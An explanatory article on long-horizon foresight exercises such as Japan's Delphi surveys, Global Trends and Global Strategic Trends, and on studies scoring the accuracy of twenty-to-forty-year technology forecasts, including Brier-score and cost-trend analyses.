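# Long-horizon foresight and the forecasting of transformative technology

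## What is long-horizon foresight, and why does it look twenty to forty years ahead?

Long-horizon foresight is the organised study of how the world might look twenty to forty years from now. Governments, armed forces and research bodies use it to guide decisions whose effects last for decades, and partly to get early notice of technologies that would change society. The practice has military roots. At the start of the Cold War, researchers at RAND, which worked for the US Air Force, devised the Delphi survey, a way of questioning experts in rounds, to estimate how technology would affect warfare. Companies took up scenario writing in the 1960s and 1970s. A 2024 slide history from the Canon Institute for Global Studies, a Japanese think tank, lists Shell's anticipation of a possible oil crisis as the first success. Japan began national technology surveys in 1971, and the United States, New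 Zealand, Germany, South Korea, Britain and France started programmes between 1991 and 1994.

### Forecasts, foresight exercises and discontinuities

A forecast states what will happen by a given date, ideally with a probability. An example is "There is a 70% chance that a crewless cargo ship will cross the Atlantic by 2045", which anyone can check in 2045. A foresight exercise is a broader, organised study of possible futures, intended to help its sponsors make decisions as well as predictions.

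Many of the people who run foresight exercises say they are not trying to predict the future. The foreword to the US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* (2021) says the goal is "not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) assumes that predicting the future is impossible. *Thinking About Tomorrow*, a handbook from the Centre for Strategic Futures in Singapore's Prime Minister's Office, explains that prediction works while the relationship between cause and effect is stable, and that foresight is for times when that relationship breaks down. The handbook borrows the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people know or can measure the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot.

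The line between a forecast and a set of possibilities is less clear in practice. The British study includes the expectation that fossil fuel use will peak before 2055, which is a forecast without a probability. The difference matters because an outsider can score a forecast once its date has passed, but can hardly do the same for a set of possibilities.

A forecast's horizon is the number of years between the date it is made and the date it is about. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, sort technology forecasts into short-term (one to five years), mid-term (six to ten) and long-term (eleven to thirty). Most business forecasts are short-term.

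Foresight exercises are also meant to anticipate transformative technologies and discontinuities. A transformative technology changes the economy or society as deeply as the steam engine or electricity did. Transformative AI is AI that would bring about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of technology far beyond its past trend, and its size is usually given as the number of years of earlier progress it equals. If an engine's efficiency has risen by 2% a year and a new design improves it by 50% at once, the jump equals about twenty years of progress at the earlier rate. A technology may transform society through decades of steady improvement, without any discontinuity, and a large jump in some obscure measure may have little effect.

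### How the studies are carried out

In a Delphi survey, the organisers send a questionnaire to a panel of experts, collect the answers anonymously and send back a summary. The experts then answer the same questions again and may revise their answers. Japan's eleventh national Delphi survey, in 2019, was a large one. Seven subcommittees with 74 members drafted 702 topics, each a piece of science or technology that might be achieved by 2050. NISTEP, the government institute for science and technology policy that runs the survey, asked how important each topic was for Japan, how competitive the country was in it, when someone somewhere in the world would achieve it, and what policy would help. Respondents chose the date from a list made up mostly of five-year bands. The first round had 6,697 respondents and the second had 5,352, who saw the first-round results before answering.

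Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, examined how this repetition changed the answers in the previous survey. Where the median date moved, it tended to move two or three years later, and on about half of the topics the spread of answers narrowed to about five years. A narrower spread means that the experts agree more, which does not show that they are right.

Scenario writers describe several different futures instead of seeking convergence, usually without giving any of them a probability. For its 2021 edition, the National Intelligence Council first projected population, environment, economics and technology, areas where its analysts thought the data allowed reasonable confidence. The analysts then examined how those forces would interact with human choices at the level of individuals and societies, states, and the international system. Finally, they identified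 a handful of key uncertainties and combined the ways these might turn out to write five accounts of the world in 2040.

Trend extrapolation is the most mechanical of the methods. The forecaster picks a quantity with a long record, fits a curve to it and extends the curve. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the curve is x(t) = x(0) · 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time. A familiar example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a microchip doubles about every two years. At that rate, the number doubles fifteen times in thirty years and grows by a factor of roughly 33,000. If the true doubling time were three years, it would double ten times and grow by a factor of about 1,000. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 1.8 after five years and 32 after thirty. The calculation also depends on the trend continuing, and the UK Ministry of Defence lists the future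 of Moore's law among its open questions. The ministry also warns that a simple extrapolation of one or a few indicators will not give a comprehensive picture.

Horizon scanning is the systematic search of research papers, news, patents and other current material for weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs of possible change. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) treats scanning as a first step in foresight that can also be done on its own. In Japan, scanning supplies material for the Delphi questionnaire. Slides from MEXT, the Japanese ministry of education and science, list what went into the 2019 survey: 233 signals from a standing collection, 54 magazine articles, suggestions from workshops with learned societies, and material from other organisations at home and abroad. The organisers also had the 923 topics of the previous survey for reference.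 The scan widened the range of material the expert committees considered, and they then used their judgement to choose the 702 topics put to respondents.

Large exercises mix the methods. For its twelfth survey, NISTEP (2024) combined horizon scanning, a Delphi survey and scenarios with "visioning", in which participants describe the future they want.

### Where the horizon comes from

The most concrete reason to look this far ahead is military. According to Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, a major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades to go from first concept to first operational use, and the underlying science often takes another ten years or more. An army that funds basic research in 2026 is therefore partly deciding which weapons it will have in the 2050s. If it guesses wrong, it may face an enemy with better weapons and be unable to catch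 up quickly.

Civilian infrastructure also requires planners to look decades ahead. The planning horizon for a power station or an aircraft design can reach half a century, and whoever approves one is relying on assumptions about demand, fuel and competing technology for most of that time.

The length of a generation is another reason to look this far ahead, on both moral and practical grounds. On the moral side, the Centre for Strategic Futures cites the builders of medieval cathedrals, who worked on what they would not live to see finished, and the Haudenosaunee principle of weighing a decision by its effect on the seventh generation to come. On the practical side, most of the people who will be working in thirty years are already alive, so demographers can say a good deal about their numbers and ages. This makes population the most reliable part of a thirty-year study, while forecasts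 of technology have no comparable basis.

The last reason to look this far ahead is to get some distance from current politics. No minister's term or budget runs twenty or thirty years. The concept writers in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures* group, for example, look past "current policy and financial horizons" to the next twenty years. By contrast, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, deals primarily with threats in the coming year.

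Nearly all of this concerns response time, the years between a decision to prepare and the preparation taking effect. Fleets, power grids and schools change slowly, so the people responsible for them want to see far ahead. But their need doesn't determine how far ahead anyone can see. That depends on warning time, the years between the first credible notice of a technology and its arrival. None of the four reasons addresses warning time. Kott and Perconti acknowledge the risk of error, holding that an inaccurate forecast is worse than none.

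### Which exercises still run

The British study has consistently looked about thirty years ahead. Its first edition, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Trends* (2003), covered the next thirty years, the fifth edition in 2014 reached to 2045, and the seventh reaches to 2055. The newest exercise in the table below comes from the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation. Its *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* presents the fifth edition of the Science Breakthrough Radar, in which researchers describe the trends they expect in their fields at three distances into the future.

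| Exercise | Sponsor | First edition; latest | Stated horizon | Revision interval | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology foresight survey | NISTEP, Japan | 1971; twelfth, final report March 2026 | 30 years (to 2055) | About 5 years | Running |
| Global Trends | National Intelligence Council, US | 1997; seventh, March 2021 | About 20 years (to 2040) | 4 years | Ended in 2025 |
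| Global Strategic Trends | Ministry of Defence, UK | 2003; seventh, 2024 | About 30 years (to 2055) | 3.5 years on average | Latest edition in use; parent unit restructured |
| Science Breakthrough Radar | GESDA, Switzerland | Fifth edition, 2026 | 5, 10 and 25 years | No fixed interval stated | Running |

The American series ended over politics, which its distant horizon might have helped it avoid. In August 2025 ODNI announced that it was eliminating the Strategic Futures Group, the team that wrote Global Trends, and said that a draft of the 2025 edition broke professional standards to push a political agenda. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the entire group would be cut. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, citing the New York Times, reports former officials' explanation that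 the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's message on fossil fuels. Judging between the two accounts would require seeing the draft. Either way, the United States lost its regular public study looking twenty years ahead. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence has closed Defence Futures as a separate group and now runs it as Defence Futures and Force Design.

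The revision interval, or time between editions, deserves as much attention as the horizon, because views about a date thirty years away can change a great deal within five. Koiwai (小岩井, 2026), a science journalist, compared the topics that Japanese respondents rated most important in the twelfth survey with those in a 2021 follow-up. Only one of the new top five, protecting control systems and connected devices from intrusion, had been in the top ten in 2021. The other four included battery recycling and the management of urban floods. The importance score of an ultralight sensor for detecting infection had earlier risen from 1.00 in 2019 to 1.44 in 2021, during the pandemic. Changes in the list of topics may explain some of this turnover, but recent events seem to have strongly influenced the ratings, even though respondents were supposed to rate importance for a society thirty years away.

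### Two claims for foresight

Sponsors make two claims for these exercises, which readers often conflate. The first is that they inform long-term investments. NISTEP's *S&T Foresight 2019* describes its survey as a source of basic information for Japan's science and technology plan, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* page describes its audience as people who develop long-term plans and capabilities. Some quantitative evidence supports this claim. Kott and Perconti had ten senior Army scientists judge 81 statements about military technology from 1990s publications, most of them about 2020, and rated the overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts can also inform investments without giving exact dates. A research manager deciding whether to fund unmanned ground vehicles needs to know that they are likely to come, but can tolerate an error of several years in the timing.

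The second claim is that foresight gives early warning of surprises. The UK Ministry of Defence offers its study as a way to reduce the likelihood of surprise, and the UN Environment Programme, according to the International Science Council, wants to identify potential disruptions early. The evidence for this claim is thin. The Council's reviewers examined 48 peer-reviewed articles and 31 other documents on foresight and scanning, and found only one formal evaluation of a horizon scan. Of the 15 issues that scan had identified, five had become much more important ten years later.

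Five out of fifteen may be a respectable yield for a search among weak signals, but it doesn't measure what the scan left out. The military study has the same limitation, because its judges scored only technologies that somebody had written down. Neither result counts missed technologies, meaning those that arrived within the horizon but were not in the forecast. A planner with a list of things to fund can tolerate a few misses, but for someone who relies on the exercise as a warning, a single miss may mean that it failed. To count misses, an evaluator has to start from the technologies that did arrive and look for them in the old lists.

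## How accurate have technology forecasts of twenty years or more been?

Researchers have scored only a few sets of long-range technology forecasts against what happened, and the share they judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%. They selected forecasts, treated dates and defined success so differently that a score means little without knowing the method behind it.

### What the researchers scored

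The most famous set of long-range technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the list with eight experts. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), each expert graded the forecasts from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that seemed absurd in hindsight. About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

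Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups, including aerospace, materials, health and defence. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were right, compared with at most 50% in any other field. The experts gave some of their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

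Albright's explanation, which Kott and Perconti quote, is that computers and communications equipment were already becoming steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could see the trend and extend it. If he is right, the 80% figure is little evidence of whether forecasters can foresee discontinuities, because a forecaster can extend a steady trend correctly for decades without being able to foresee a break from it.

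The military study introduced in the previous section found the same divide thirty years later. Kott and Perconti drew their 81 statements from a news magazine article, a think-tank report, an analyst's book, the findings of an army study project and a novel by an army intelligence officer, all published between 1991 and 2000. The ten judges could skip statements outside their expertise, so between four and ten of them assessed each one. They scored statements on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The mean score was 0.76.

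Technologies for gathering and handling information scored 0.87 on average, and technologies with physical effects scored 0.65. Scores ranged from 0.95 for sensors to 0.50 for weapons fired at visible targets. The gap between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0044 if half-true statements count as right, and p = 0.035 if they count as wrong). Albright used different forecasts, different judges and an earlier period, so the agreement between the studies is better evidence than either result alone.

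Kott and Perconti also give two higher figures: 81% of the statements were at least half true, and 89% pointed to a line of research where scientists had made significant advances and were still working. The last measure is very forgiving, since a technology that was promising in 1996 and still unfinished two decades later can count as a success.

They also describe a much smaller study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), who went back to 18 scenarios about mental health care written in 1981. The forecasters had predicted that nine would occur within thirty years and that nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time. This is some evidence of skill, but the sample is tiny and covers a single field.

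The lowest score comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which compared forecasts made by different methods and over different horizons. Kott and Perconti report success rates of 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for eleven years or more. They add that Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers because there were so few. The 14% therefore covers forecasts of eleven to twenty years, although writers on long-range forecasting often cite it alongside results for thirty-year forecasts.

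Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a follow-up to learn how far it could rely on long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts concern technology, population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment. Of 761 forecasts specific enough to assess, the researchers could establish the outcome of 435. Among the 260 with horizons of more than twenty years, 36% were right, about the same as at shorter horizons. Across all horizons, 37% of technology forecasts were right. Of the forecasts from a 1964 RAND study that relied mostly on expert opinion, only about 16% were right.

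| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from one 1967 book | 33 years | Average grade of 2 or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about ground warfare | 20–29 years for most | The system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 scenarios about mental health care | 30 years | The development occurred, or failed to, as predicted | 72% |
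| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts by various methods | 11–20 years | The event came close to the stated year | 14% |
| Mullins | 260 forecasts in several fields | More than 20 years | The event came close to the stated year | 36% |

### How 14% and 76% can both be true

Much depends on the rule. Suppose that in 1990 a defence analyst writes, "By 2010, a driverless vehicle will be able to carry supplies to soldiers across open country."

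Under Kott and Perconti's rule, this forecast is right if the vehicle exists in any technologically developed country by 2010, no matter how much earlier it appeared. It counts as existing if engineers have built a complete system and qualified it in tests, if a company is selling one, or if an army is using one, even experimentally.

Fye and colleagues required the event to occur within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the stated year. For this twenty-year forecast, the margin is six years, so the vehicle has to arrive between 2004 and 2016.

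| When the vehicle arrives | Existence by the date | Within 30% of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Right | Wrong (three years before the window opens) |
| 2008 | Right | Right |
| 2014 | Wrong | Right |
| Never | Wrong | Wrong |

Each rule is stricter than the other in some cases. The existence rule allows any early arrival, while the 30% rule allows a delay of up to six years. The difference matters to anyone who wants early warning. If the vehicle arrives in 2001, an army that planned to have its defences ready in 2010 is nine years late, yet the forecast still counts as correct under the existence rule.

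Mullins, who also used the 30% rule, statistically analysed 423 forecasts. Of these, 152 (36%) came true within the permitted window and 236 (56%) came true at some point, including those that came true early or late, so ignoring the date raises the success rate by twenty percentage points. Fye and colleagues found that expert judgement was best at predicting whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

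Mullins concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to put an event too late as too early. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal account, describes futurists in line with the common belief that they judge feasibility well but are often too optimistic about timing. Mullins's result doesn't rule out a good deal of optimism, because the error in years can be measured only for events that have happened. Of the 423 forecasts, 187 were for events that have not happened, such as human hibernation, which was forecast for 2000, and these are left out of the average delay.

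The two scores also rest on different definitions of arrival. Kott and Perconti deliberately assessed whether technologies were ready, not whether they were in use, because whether an army fields a weapon depends on wars and budgets as well as engineering. That makes sense for someone choosing which research to fund. It is a weaker test for the study of transformative technologies, because a technology changes society through widespread use, and a prototype can pass all its trials without ever being widely used.

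The choice of statements may also have affected the results. Kott and Perconti left out claims that were too vague to assess, technologies too secret to judge from public sources, purely naval or aerial technologies, and all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well became a statement that it would be available.

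Removing a caveat can make a forecaster look less accurate, because it turns a claim that can hardly be wrong ("it is possible") into one that can ("it will be available"). It also erases the difference between confident and tentative forecasts, so readers can't tell from the 76% figure whether the forecasters knew which of their ideas were more likely to come true.

Some of the statements also look easy to get right, such as that computers would be widely used on the battlefield and that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s. One forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun to operate on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on ground or air platforms, so one of them was bound to be right.

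Measured accuracy also depends on how generously judges treat near misses. Andy Hines, a futurist who teaches at the University of Houston, graded Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts himself because Albright's result seemed low to him. He judged that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and that another 25% had come close. Counting the near misses as correct gives 74%, almost exactly Kott and Perconti's figure.

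The evidence doesn't show precisely how much dates, definitions, selection and leniency each contribute to the gap. Measuring that would require scoring a single set of forecasts under both rules. A planner who needs to know roughly when something will arrive should expect a success rate closer to the 14% or 36% than to the 76%.

### How much the record can teach

In a 2019 review of existing studies for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn very little from them about how feasible long-range forecasting is. He criticized the old forecasts as much as the studies that score them.

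Many forecasts are too loosely worded to judge. The 1964 RAND study predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a machine that played chess better than any human would qualify. It also predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without giving a level of accuracy. Other forecasts from the period are clear, such as a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others, though they succeeded about as often. Mullins could verify the outcome of only one forecast from *Global Trends 2015*, an early edition of the American series that ended in 2025, and that forecast was wrong.

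Even a clear forecast may be hard to check decades later. Muehlhauser's review cites a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers found two sources of population figures, but neither had a count for 2000, so they had to estimate.

Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are. This is a serious defect, because a 45% success rate is poor for someone who claimed to be 90% sure but quite good for someone who claimed to be 40% sure. Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to stating a probability. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. On a separate list of "less likely" innovations, they would accept roughly even bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser calculates that these odds correspond to probabilities of about 17% to 83%, so they must have thought each item on the main list more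 than 83% likely.

The Brier score penalizes such overconfidence. It is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener had put 90% on every item and 45% had come true, their average score would be 0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45. A reader in 1967 who put 50% on every item would have scored 0.25, which on these assumptions is better than Kahn and Wiener's score.

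A success rate also means little without a benchmark, because a forecaster can reach 100% by predicting only the obvious. The best benchmark would be a poll from the time showing what ordinary educated people expected, but such polls rarely exist. Mullins instead calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time under the 30% rule. That figure depends on assumptions about the guesser, including that the event could fall anywhere within a span of 59 years, and Muehlhauser doesn't find it convincing.

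The statistics also don't support Mullins's conclusion that every forecasting method beats a random guess. Mullins tested whether each method did significantly worse than the 21% success rate of random guessing. None did, but that doesn't show that they did better. In the final sample, forecasts from expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, slightly less often than random guesses would. Forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded 49% of the time, significantly more often than those from expert opinion.

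Muehlhauser also objects that Mullins applied the 30% rule as if every forecast were a claim about when something will first happen, which fits some forecasts badly. For example, a 1980 study predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000. Because the horizon was twenty years, the forecast counts as correct if the population reached that number at any time from 1994 to 2006, even though the forecast was for 2000 specifically.

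The forecasters may also have had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies, or funded by the same sponsors, went back to check them. Without randomised experiments, it is hard to know whether a more successful method was better or was used on easier questions. He also questions how relevant the old forecasts are, since forecasters today may use different methods and ask different questions. He thinks the political scientist Philip Tetlock's work on geopolitical forecasts avoids most of these problems, though very few of its long-range forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the main results in 2005.

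*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) takes a more favourable view. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether a poor record should make people dismiss forecasts of transformative AI. He asked a small firm, Arb Research, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, using only their non-fiction. The three were famous for entertaining stories, not for accurate predictions, so this was meant to avoid the usual bias of remembering only the forecasters who succeeded.

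Asimov was right in 44% of the predictions he made thirty or more years ahead, Clarke in 47% and Heinlein in 32%, excluding those too ambiguous to score. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to read documents and look at photographs. He also expected ground vehicles that travelled a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983.

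Karnofsky finds Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He thinks people who consider the future seriously often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right. He accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but treats this as a separate fault, because someone who is right half the time about surprising things is still useful even if they claimed to be certain.

That distinction is sound, and Muehlhauser's evidence on Kahn and Wiener is compatible with it. The data behind the favourable verdict are weaker. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Arb also graded each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Clarke was right on 58% of his hardest predictions, those graded 4 or 5, which was better than his overall rate,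 and Asimov also did slightly better than usual on his. One would expect harder predictions to fail more often. The numbers are small, but a prediction may also look bolder to a grader who knows it came true.

Results also depend on which forecasters are assessed. Karnofsky cites two assessments of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false. Among those for 2019, false or mostly false predictions outnumbered true or mostly true ones by almost three to one. Hines reports that Kurzweil himself claimed to have been wrong only 3% of the time. Dan Luu, who took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, disputes Karnofsky's verdict and considers the overall record bad.

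Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear numerical standard for a good record, so part of this disagreement is about how hard the predictions were. The scores rule out the claim that nobody can say anything useful about technology thirty years ahead, but they don't justify 90% confidence in a long list of specific innovations.

### The missed technologies

None of the other studies counted missed technologies either, so the record as a whole can't show how often long-range forecasts give early notice of a surprise. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps a far more profound limitation than the difficulties of judging forecasts, and they consider failing to predict a technology just as serious as predicting one falsely. They warn that a country that fails to anticipate an important weapon could suffer a catastrophic surprise.

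A high accuracy score does not measure what share of important new technologies the forecasters anticipated. A mean of 0.76 on 81 statements is equivalent to about 62 correct ones. Suppose each correct statement described a different significant new technology for ground warfare. The forecasters would then have anticipated 78% of such technologies if 80 arrived by 2020, but 21% if 300 did, with the same accuracy score.

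Scoring well on accuracy and avoiding surprise can be conflicting goals. A short list of safe predictions helps forecasters score well, but to avoid being surprised they need to include many unlikely possibilities, most of which will never happen. A list made for early warning might therefore be useful even if it scored only 14%, provided that the few correct items included the ones that mattered.

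Kott and Perconti's exclusions also matter more here than they did for accuracy. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which are among the areas where a surprise would do most harm. They also left out vague statements, but the first hint of a new technology is likely to be vague, so this may discard the weak signals that horizon scanning is supposed to collect.

Keeping the vague statements would create a different problem, because the evaluator would have to decide how close a forecast must come to count as advance warning. The 1964 RAND study predicted a central store of data with "wide access" for retrieving information, in operation between 1971 and 1991. A generous judge could call that a forecast of the internet, but a strict one could object that the internet has no central store and that a government reading the forecast in 1964 would have prepared for something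 quite different. The number of missed technologies therefore depends on who judges the forecasts and who lists the technologies that arrived.

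## How fast does forecasting skill fall as the horizon lengthens?

In studies of technology lists, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts got much worse beyond ten years, while Mullins found almost no decline. Neither result is conclusive, because different people answered different questions at each horizon. A better test is to ask the same people the same question for several future dates, with a probability for each. Where a quantity has a long record, a researcher can also make a forecast from a past date using only earlier data, then compare it with what happened. In both kinds of test, the loss of skill depends heavily on the subject. At a 25-year horizon, forecasters do well on some questions and barely better than a base rate on others.

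### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Tetlock's project on expert political judgement, whose main results he published in 2005, comes closest to the first test. It mostly concerned events up to five years away. Experts struggled to outperform people from other fields, or a simple extrapolation of base rates, in forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, though reviewers often exaggerated how badly they had done. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. The 2005 results didn't cover horizons beyond five years, but Tetlock had also asked a few questions about 10 and 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022.

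Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji because including them would have made the task too easy. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%) ended in a change.

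They used the Brier score, in which lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't.

Across the three horizons, experts averaged 0.034 on nuclear proliferation and non-experts averaged 0.057. On borders, experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Experts | Non-experts | Base rate given for every case |
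|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the score of a hypothetical forecaster who knew in advance what share of cases would change, but not which ones. This is a demanding benchmark because nobody knew that share in 1988 or 1997.

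The benchmark also helps in reading the other columns, because Brier scores rise with the horizon even if skill stays the same. More events happen in 25 years than in five, so there is more to get wrong. Between 5 and 25 years, the benchmark rises by about 0.08 in both subjects. The forecasters' scores rose by about 0.04 on nuclear weapons and 0.09 on borders, so the rising base rate does not fully explain why their scores on borders worsened.

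Tetlock and colleagues report that error grew 2.5 times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons. That figure is the ratio of two slopes, 0.005 and 0.002 a year, each rounded to one digit, so the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7. How far forecasters reduced the benchmark's error is easier to interpret. On nuclear weapons, experts reduced it by roughly two-thirds at ten years and half at twenty-five. On borders, both groups reduced it by more than a third at ten years but only about an eighth at twenty-five.

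The proliferation experts were good at telling countries apart. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators, adds that the experts' false alarms accumulated more slowly than the non-experts' at every horizon, whatever probability counted as an alarm. Neither group was consistently ahead on borders.

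Poast (2023) suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* that proliferation is so technical that even a well-informed outsider will miss key insights. Tetlock and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which is that building a bomb relies on well-understood engineering principles, whereas nobody has equally good principles for predicting when a border will move.

The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues stress. Only four participants in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as proliferation experts, largely by their own description, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose questions about slow-changing matters to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and the period turned out to be fairly quiet. All five nuclear "yes" outcomes come from just three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both years' lists. The experts kept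 their lead when the researchers treated only those three countries as hard cases. This weakens the objection that the experts had merely dismissed the obvious non-candidates, but it doesn't show that they would do as well in another period.

The answer scale was another weakness. Participants could only give probabilities in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1, and the researchers told them to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The rounding has little effect on Brier scores, but it hides the difference between unlikely and impossible events, which anyone who wants early warning of rare events needs to know.

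### From a yearly chance to a 25-year chance

Asking about several horizons also shows whether a person's answers are consistent. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

The term 1 − f is the chance that the event does not happen in a given year. Raising it to the power T gives the chance that the event does not happen in T years, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that it happens at least once. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years and a 63% chance over a century.

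People commonly make two mistakes when they use a yearly chance to work out the chance over a longer period. Some add the yearly chances, which turns 1% a year into certainty after a hundred years. Others average them, which leaves the answer at 1% however long the period. The correct figure for 1% a year over 25 years is 22%. Adding gives 25%, which is close, while averaging gives an answer 22 times too low. The error from adding grows with the yearly chance. At 5% a year, adding gives an impossible 125% over 25 years, and the correct figure is 72%. Averaging is the more dangerous mistake for the rare events that foresight exercises are supposed to catch, because it makes a risk that builds up over decades look negligible.

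The participants did better than either shortcut would suggest. Their 10-year and 25-year answers differed by an average of 8 percentage points from what the formula gives for their own five-year answers, and by 10 points from what adding gives. Most of those whose five-year answer was 10% or more raised their later answers too little. A 10% chance over five years implies 41% over 25 if the risk stays constant.

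The coarse scale makes this comparison less reliable. Someone who thought the five-year chance was 4% had to enter zero, which compounds to zero over 25 years, whereas 4% compounds to about 18%. The formula also assumes that the chance stays constant. If engineers are making progress towards a technology, its chance of arriving may rise each year, and compounding this year's chance will then give too low a forecast.

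### Technologies with a cost trend

Established technologies usually have a record of past costs that forecasters can extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well this works on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They forecast later costs from each possible past date, using the preceding few years of data, and measured the errors. This produced more than 6,000 forecasts at horizons of up to twenty years.

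Their model is a random walk with drift. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

The shocks have a standard deviation of σ, and their effects do not fade. If a shortage of materials makes solar modules 10% more expensive this year, the model applies next year's fall to the higher price. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes, multiplies it by τ and adds the result to today's value.

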